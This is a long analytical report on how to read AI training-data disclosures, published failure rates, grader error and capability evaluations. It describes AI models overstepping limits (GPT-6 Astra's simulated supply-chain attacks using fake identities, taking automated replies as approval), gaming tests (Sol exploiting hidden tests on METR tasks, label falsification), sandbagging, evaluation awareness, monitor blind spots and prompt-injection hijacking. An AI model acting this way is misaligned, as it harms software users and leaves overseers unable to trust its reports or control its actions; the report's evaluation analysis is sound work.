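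It can also be unclear what counts as removing a text. When Shi and colleagues looked for texts outside OLMo 2's training data, they rejected any text that shared 20% or more of its short word sequences with that data. No candidate passed in two categories, one of which was scientific papers. A developer that deletes a paper may still have trained on much of its wording in other texts, so a disclosure should state how closely a text had to match the deleted material before the filter removed it.

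### What an auditor could check with the data

With direct access to the training data, an auditor can search it instead of relying on a statistical guess. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched the 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's published training data for any passage of at least 40 words that also appeared in their supposedly new documents. They found and removed 156 documents with such overlaps. An auditor could search a commercial developer's data for a safety test's questions, or for pages from websites that had opted out of AI training. The auditor could also rerun the developer's filter on the original files and count what it missed. None of these checks would be possible with access to the model's weights alone.

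A search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced a text even though their training data contained none of its original word sequences. An auditor would therefore also need to search for text with similar meaning and report what the search could have missed.

The auditor also has to know that the company has handed over everything. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a model trained on the files provided, by checking that the model predicts them better than comparable new text. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to show that there were no other files, because nobody knows what to test for. To look for omissions, the auditor has to examine company records as well as the data, such as crawler logs, storage records and payments to data vendors. An invoice for a dataset that is missing from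 the files would be better evidence of an omission than most tests of the model.

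## What a published failure rate means

Outsiders can check claims about how a model behaves more easily than claims about its training data, because they can run the model and count what goes wrong. The result is usually a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Someone first has to decide what counts as a failure, which cases to include, who or what grades the answers, and which safeguards to leave on. Different choices can give the same model very different rates, and developers usually make these choices themselves.

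### Unwanted answers in sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three measurements of the effect. An automated grader scored the old and new models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each subject area. Clinicians compared the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI estimated how much the rate of unwanted answers had fallen in live traffic.

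| Subject | Unwanted answers on the automated test | Fall on the automated test | Fall in live traffic | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% before, 8% after | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% before, 9% after | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% before, 3% after | 94% | 80% | 42% |

For psychosis and mania, OpenAI could have announced an improvement of 89%, 65% or 39%. The clinicians' figures use a different baseline, so they don't contradict the others. OpenAI led with the live-traffic figures, which was probably the fairest choice.

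None of these numbers shows how often the new model answers badly. OpenAI picked the test conversations because its models were likely to fail on them, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that such error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The live-traffic figures are reductions with no starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The reductions mean that 20 to 35% of the earlier failures remained, but heise online's *ChatGPT* misread them and concluded that more than 20% of answers still fell short.

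OpenAI also estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week. Both figures describe the same traffic, so a company could publish a lower rate by counting messages instead of users. Small detection errors can also distort these estimates. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, the measured rate would be 0.01% even if no user showed any such signs. OpenAI makes a similar point by comparing its detector to a test for a rare disease, and says its estimates may change materially.

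The grading is uncertain too. When clinicians rated the same answers, they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. A score of 92% on the automated test therefore means that 92% of the answers matched OpenAI's written guide to good behaviour, as its grader applied it. Another group of psychiatrists might have written a somewhat different guide.

### Hallucinations in conversations that users flagged

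A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the company's newer models on old ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations, then measured how many answers contained any error and how many repeated the flagged one. It found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautioned that it expected the rates to be much higher than in ordinary use, because these conversations were especially prone to hallucination.

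A failure rate that counts every answer containing an error penalises long answers, so a model could score better by saying less. If each factual claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims has a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has an 18% chance.

The test also includes only errors that users noticed and reported. If ChatGPT gives someone the wrong year for a battle and they never check it, the conversation won't be in the test. So the published rate can be far higher than the everyday rate and still leave out the errors that are hardest to spot.

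Building a test from old models' failures also favours new models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up of the first model's mistakes, the first model would fail nearly every time and the second only 10% of the time, although they are equally accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models did worse on its test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) partly because the prompts came from attacks on past models. For the hallucination test, OpenAI says only that the conversations came from "prior models", so readers can't tell how much the selection helped Astra.

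### Attacks on targets outside the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 28 September 2026, AISI announced that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%.

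These rates come from very unusual conditions. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as though someone had left the internet connection on by accident. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the separate programs meant to block such attacks. Other language models simulated every system that Astra contacted, and Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, which may have changed how it behaved. The 29.2% rate is therefore not the chance that Astra will attack someone else's software when a user asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. But the test shows that the model itself can't be relied on to stay within its limits, which matters if the classifiers fail.

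A small change to the instructions made a large difference to the failure rate. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains why the first figure is 12% rather than 29.2%. It is also debatable which attacks count as unsanctioned, because Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

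On OpenAI's own tests, the same two models came out in the opposite order.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated hacking challenges | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's hacking problems with a planted shortcut | Mounting a substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulated office work, without rules on asking for approval | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
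| The same office work, with those rules | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Apollo Research's simulated research task | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

The planted shortcut is the closest comparison with AISI's test, because both gave a model a very hard hacking problem and an illicit way round it, with cyber safeguards off. OpenAI designed its version after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company says it did not build training exercises to match the test, though it penalises cheating in training generally. Perhaps Astra learned to leave the test's infrastructure alone but not outside software. A buyer who saw only one of the two results would be badly misled about which model is more likely to break out of its task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives another figure for Sol, which AISI found attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, counting any out-of-scope or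 prohibited action taken to complete a task.

In the office-work results, Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without rules on when to ask the user for approval, and less than three times Astra's with them. These rules are a safeguard that OpenAI's customers get by default. The first comparison is better for judging the models and the second for judging the products, so a developer should publish both.

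### What a clean test can rule out

A published failure rate of zero needs to be read as carefully as any other. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of getting *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million conversations would produce 30,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean results.

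Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception in AI models, found that Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs when the instructions explained the harm bad data would do. This puts the upper bound on the failure rate under those instructions at 0.015%. AISI's stricter test gives a much less precise estimate, because 2 attacks in 500 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

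The rule holds only if the tests are independent. A developer could reach 10,000 tests by running 100 prompts 100 times each. If a model that fails on a prompt tends to fail every time, those runs provide little more information than 100 tests, and the upper bound is closer to 3%. The bound also applies only to cases like the ones tested, so 10,000 English answers without a failure provide little evidence about answers in Welsh.

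A failure rate per attempt is a reasonable measure of risk for a user who asks once, but it greatly understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If a safeguard has an independent probability *p* of failing on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A script could make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon.

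The effect of repeated attempts also depends on whether failures are spread evenly across scenarios or concentrated in a few. In tests reported by OpenAI, the security company Gray Swan tried to hijack models by hiding instructions in material they were reading. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Astra succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Astra's result would imply a chance of about 0.6% per attempt, and a 45% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But the result would also be 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in that share of scenarios and never in the rest, and then further attempts would not help the attacker. Publishing the rate at several numbers of attempts, as OpenAI did here for 1, 10 and 15, helps readers distinguish between these possibilities.

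### Graders that make mistakes

Developers can't have people read millions of answers, so they mostly use another AI model to grade them. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good answers. In a million answers there are 1,000 failures, and the grader catches 900 of them but also flags 9,990 good answers. The reported failure rate is then 1.09%, almost eleven times the true one, and only about 8% of the flagged answers are actual failures.

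If *s* is the share of failures the grader catches, *f* is the share of good answers it wrongly flags and *r* is the reported rate, then *r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives the correction:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction is least reliable when failures are rare. If the developer had measured the false-flag rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate, and at 1.1% the corrected rate would be negative. To measure a 1% false-flag rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 150,000 good answers by hand.

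A better approach is for people to check every flagged answer. They would read 10,890 answers, confirm 900 failures, and divide by the 90% catch rate to estimate 1,000 failures in total. This estimate depends on the catch rate, which is hard to measure because the 100 missed failures are scattered among 989,110 answers that nobody has read. Testers can estimate the catch rate by planting known failures, as long as they resemble the real ones.

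Grader error matters much less when failures are common. The same grader would measure a true rate of 30% as 27.7%. So the gap between Astra and Sol on AISI's test is unlikely to be a grading mistake, while a published rate of 0.05% could easily be mostly false flags.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed on each prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt produces the bad output, either by sampling many answers to the same prompt or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its failure probability is 0.1%.

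Much of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers use the ten with the highest probabilities of failure to predict how bad the worst prompt would be in a larger set. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of failure and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. By assuming this pattern continues, a tester who has tried 1,000 prompts and seen no failures could predict that the worst of 10,000 will fail 1 time in 100 and the worst of 100,000 will fail 1 time in 10.

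Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*c*), and it estimates *c* by fitting a straight line to the ten worst prompts on a suitable scale. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict hundred-year floods from shorter records. The forecast gives the chance of at least one failure in the larger set, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each prompt.

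Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average miss was still a factor of about 50, because some errors were very large. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

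That is useful as an early warning, but not precise enough for a published rate. The researchers never tested forecasts for prompt sets more than a thousand times larger than the original, while a popular chatbot handles billions of requests. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts, and they did not test attackers who change their approach after each refusal. Failures can also increase because users copy each other. Suppose a service has 1,000 failures in 100 million conversations, and somebody then posts a jailbreak that works half the time. If 10,000 people try it, failures rise to 6,000 although the model hasn't changed.

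OpenAI used a different method to forecast how Astra would behave in Codex, its coding tool. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees, removed the last turn of each conversation and had both Astra and Sol write a new one. A language model simulated the responses of the tools they used. An AI monitor graded each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra at level 3 or above 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). It also flagged Astra at level 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks, for behaviour such as overstating its success. OpenAI could therefore have published a failure rate of about 0.06% or about 14% for the same work, depending on whether it counted only flags at level 3 or above or all flags.

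Real tasks are better than invented prompts, but they come from past use, and people give a more capable model harder jobs and supervise it less. OpenAI says the results mainly reflect internal use, because its employees use the tool differently from its customers. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would indicate a broader harmful plan, but by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 0.0055%, or 5,500 cases in 100 million tasks.

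The comparison also assumes that the monitor catches the same share of each model's serious failures. The monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning generally reveals less than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious failures but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a reduction of 30% instead of the reported 53%.

### Publishing rates from live traffic

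If developers had to publish failure rates for a random sample of real conversations, they would have less room to choose easy cases than self-driving companies had in their disengagement reports. OpenAI's 2025 figures show that a developer can estimate at least how such rates change. Real conversations also take place with the safeguards that customers get, and they include odd requests that no tester would think of.

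Privacy is a serious objection to grading users' conversations, because the ones that most need checking are often the ones people would least like a stranger to read. Greater precision makes the problem worse, because it requires grading more conversations. Estimating a failure rate to within about a fifth requires finding roughly 100 failures, which at a rate of 0.1% means grading 100,000 conversations. An automated grader inside the company could do the first pass, and a small vetted team could read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, with names removed. The company would publish only the totals. Removing names doesn't fully protect someone who has described their job, town and illness, so the team should work under strict rules on copying and retention. Some business customers may also have contracts that stop the developer from keeping their conversations, and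 the developer should report what share of traffic it had to leave out.

Developers could still game the figures. The easiest way is to refuse more, since a model that declines every question about medicine gives no dangerous medical advice. A rule should require developers to publish the rate of unnecessary refusals alongside the failure rate. A developer could also lower the rate by counting more low-risk uses. If 1,000 failures occur in 100 million conversations, adding 100 million automated calls that summarise emails without any failures halves the rate. Or a developer could tighten its safeguards during the sampled week and relax them afterwards. A regulator could prevent this by waiting until a week has ended before selecting it for the sample.

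Even honest failure rates from live use are hard to compare between companies. Suppose 2% of conversations on a companionship app involve a person in distress and the model handles 5% of those badly, for an overall failure rate of 0.1%. On a coding tool, only 0.1% of conversations involve a person in distress, but the model handles 20% of them badly, for an overall rate of 0.02%. The coding tool is four times as likely to fail a person in distress, even though its overall rate is one-fifth of the app's. Demographers solve the same problem when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations by calculating what each rate would be with a standard mix of ages. A regulator could do the same with a standard mix of conversations, or just publish a separate rate for each type.

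Live traffic is a poor guide to catastrophic failures, which may not have happened yet. Assessing them requires deliberate tests with safeguards turned off, like AISI's. Failure rates from live traffic are most useful for frequent harms such as bad medical advice, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

### What a reporting standard would have to fix in advance

Developers can already describe their methods in a footnote, but making their rates comparable would require a standard that someone else had set before the developers saw the results. The standard would need to define failure, with severity levels and worked examples of borderline cases, such as an attack that follows an automated reply about using one's best judgement. It would also have to specify whether to count individual failures or runs with at least one failure. In one of its own cyber tests, AISI counted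 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is either a failure in 8% of runs or 16 failures per 100 runs.

The cases should come from a random sample of use or from a test that the developer didn't write. Because developers can train on a published test, the standard would need secret questions that an outside body replaces regularly. When the questions or the grader change, the developer should run the same model on both versions so that readers can separate a change in the test from a change in the model. OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card.

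Every developer should use the same grader, or publish its own grader's catch rate and false-flag rate on a shared set of hand-marked answers. Each rate should come with the raw counts and an upper bound, so that nobody can present zero failures in 50 tests as proof of safety. The report should also name the exact version of the model, the instructions it ran with, how much reasoning it could do, how many attempts each case allowed and which safeguards were on. These details go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that AISI had already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers should not assume the 29.2% applies to that model.

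If all this is set in advance, the first version of the standard will contain mistakes that developers must follow until the next revision. It would be sensible to start with a few common harms for which people broadly agree on what a failure is, and to let developers publish other figures alongside the required ones. Bad instructions for a medicine dose would be a better place to start than emotional reliance, on which even the clinicians often disagreed.

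## What capability evaluations can establish

A capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do, whereas a failure rate describes how often it goes wrong. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a company's network or guide a novice through making a toxin. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. They would most like to publish that a model can't do something dangerous, but that is the hardest finding to establish.

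### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A capability evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because nobody can try every set-up. A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can. If it fails 50 times, it might still succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. If a developer's simple set-up scores 40% and a contractor's better one scores 65%, the model's ability is at least 65%, and the 40% mostly reflected the developer's limited elicitation.

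A low score therefore isn't enough to show that a model is below a danger level. The developer also has to show that its testers tried about as hard as a capable attacker would, and that the gap between the score and the danger level is wide enough to cover what the testers missed. Both are judgements, and they go out of date because attackers can keep improving their tools for as long as the model is available.

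The UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results establish that both Astra models can break into the network. They don't rule out that Sol could too, though they make it very probable that Sol is weaker.

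Even Astra's success applies only to the test conditions. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the network was simulated. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

A model can also pass a test without having the capability being tested. It may have memorised the answer, exploited a flaw in the scoring program, or taken a test that accepts bad work. All three have happened in recent evaluations. Testers also choose the tasks, the model's instructions and tools, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the threshold for passing, and any of these choices can change the result.

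### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability for two years, has 500 problems taken from the history of 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. The model passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote for their own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details missing from the problem description. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests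 checked for features the model hadn't been asked to add.

These percentages apply only to the 138 hard problems, not to all 500 in the benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so flaws in the test may partly explain why top scores were rising slowly.

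Leaked answers raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, which would be worth 6.2 percentage points on the full set. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. Bad tests could therefore lower a published score while memorised answers raised it, and nobody could separate the two effects from the score alone.

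OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the advice. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have the opposite fault from the earlier benchmark: their tests are so lax that an incomplete repair passes. Human reviewers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the AI-assisted review put it at 4.1%. The best models were passing 80.3% of tasks by then. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must have been both broken and passed.

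Benchmark makers usually protect against leaks by keeping their questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American government's AI testing centre and kept private. But OpenAI could audit the two programming benchmarks only because it could read the tasks and the tests, so someone other than the maker of a secret benchmark needs to check its answer key in confidence.

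### The software around the model

A model needs other software, called scaffolding or a harness, to carry out its actions and decide what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how much that software can matter. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the day of Astra's release. Astra scored 62.7% in a set-up that is the same for every company's models, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve its private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The higher score cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

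Little of the gap between the two headline scores comes from their different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the common set-up and 98.6% with OpenAI's. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. More reasoning didn't always help, since with the common set-up Astra scored only 17.5% at the low setting, worse than with none. A tester who had tried only the low setting with that set-up would have badly underestimated the model.

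OpenAI had already found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when two memory settings were on. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and deleting the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to keep working out the same game.

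Both of Astra's scores are correct. The common set-up is better for ranking models, as ARC Prize argues, because every company gets the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, because a malicious customer can turn on the same features. Comparing scores from different set-ups is misleading. OpenAI put 99.9% in its launch announcement, and many reports compared that with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the common set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage did so. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

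Safety training can also hide ability. A model that refuses to answer a chemistry question gets no marks, even if it knows the answer. Testers therefore ask for a version with the refusals removed, or count refusals as successes, as OpenAI does in some of its dangerous-capability tests. Counting refusals as successes gives a deliberately high estimate of the model's ability.

The number of attempts matters more for some dangers than for others. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries will fail most single-attempt tests. That success rate may be good enough for a hacker, who can see immediately whether an attack worked and try again. Someone growing a pathogen might lose weeks of work and scarce materials on each failure, and might not know which step went wrong.

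### One model, three time horizons

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 failed because of scoring. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to about a day. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

METR does this by fitting a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the horizon, the estimated chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of *β*.

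Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case Sol hid code in a draft submission that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR (2026) published what happens to the estimate under each way of treating these attempts:

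| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

With *β* set to 1 for illustration, the three horizons imply success rates of 22%, 64% and 87% on a 40-hour task. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding the exploit took a different and more worrying kind of skill. Discarding the attempts isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is extrapolated from tasks that take a day or less.

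METR did not call any of the three a robust measurement. Its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had produced a far more usable estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. As models approach the limit of what a set of tasks can measure, the result depends on the few long tasks that remain, so a handful of disputed attempts can change it substantially.

This uncertainty can determine whether a safety requirement applies. Suppose a developer's safety policy required stricter security for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. Sol would fall below that threshold under the first treatment and above it under the other two. A developer that chose the treatment after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the requirement applied. The policy should specify the treatment beforehand, along with what happens when the interval includes the threshold.

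METR still concluded that Sol was not capable of fully automating AI research. This was a reasonable judgement, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under examination, rather than on the test result.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes it harder to infer from tests how the model will behave in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.5%. The new model looks four times as safe, although it would behave the same with customers.

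A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes do this when told to. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. These experiments show that models can sandbag, but not that any model has done so on its own initiative in a real evaluation. Even so, they make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. They don't weaken the evidence from a genuine success, since a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

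Measuring a model's awareness of being tested is difficult because testers mostly have to rely on its written reasoning. OpenAI looks for passages where a model considers how someone will grade or monitor it, and separately for cases where it acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the test. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the Astra system card to stress that it counted only thoughts the model had written down. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may have noticed fewer of them or written less about them.

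METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in Sol. It was still somewhat reassured by the model's open cheating and attempts at concealment, because OpenAI had detected and shared them. METR would become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A better result could therefore count against a developer. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't determine whether a model behaves better or has only learned to avoid detection, and that assessors would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

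Testers can reduce the problem by making their tests resemble real work, as OpenAI did when it replayed its employees' old coding tasks. Longer tests can also show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may miss this, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

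### What outside evaluators have found

Outsiders have their strongest record in finding holes in safeguards, where one successful attack proves the hole exists. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such cases. In one, CAISI, the US government's testing centre (since renamed CAISSI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

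From May to August 2025, the British institute tried to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had access to prototypes of the safeguards, a model with some protections removed, OpenAI's internal policies and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. OpenAI could also switch off individual protections so that the testers could probe the others. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Among other things, it found faults in the product's settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. The institute made this contribution even though OpenAI's other testing campaigns on these safeguards took more than 5,000 hours.

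These are OpenAI's own accounts, and a company has good reason to publicise flaws it has already fixed. But other evidence supports the general point. The AI Security Institute says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

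Most outside evaluations are much more limited. Charnock and colleagues note that assessors have typically tested models through an API, an interface for sending requests from outside software. OpenAI gave METR the final Sol model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions in writing, but METR tested the model only remotely. Apollo Research had roughly three days to test Astra, according to the software company MindStudio. That is enough time for thousands of automated runs of a ready-made test, but leaves little time to read the results and build new tests to investigate anything suspicious.

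When evaluators test a model can matter as much as how long they have to test it. AISI found a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A developer could avoid this by leaving a few days between the last change and the launch for a retest.

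### Testing by permission

Governments mostly depend on companies' consent to evaluate their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release but has no legal power to demand a model. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not give AISI their next models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so access did not end completely. But a developer that can decline can also choose which of its models outsiders examine.

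The British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will buy staff and computing power, but neither helps AISI evaluate a model it never receives. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

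American testing is voluntary too, and harder to follow from outside. Semafor reported that the Trump administration told a few companies it wouldn't publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, and that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing wouldn't know enough to take part. Readers also can't judge the significance of a government review without knowing what it involves.

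### Reporting a result so that others can check it

Developers who publish test results in system cards can give the public evidence for their safety claims and let outsiders examine their methods, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025). The study compares companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a standard for such reports.

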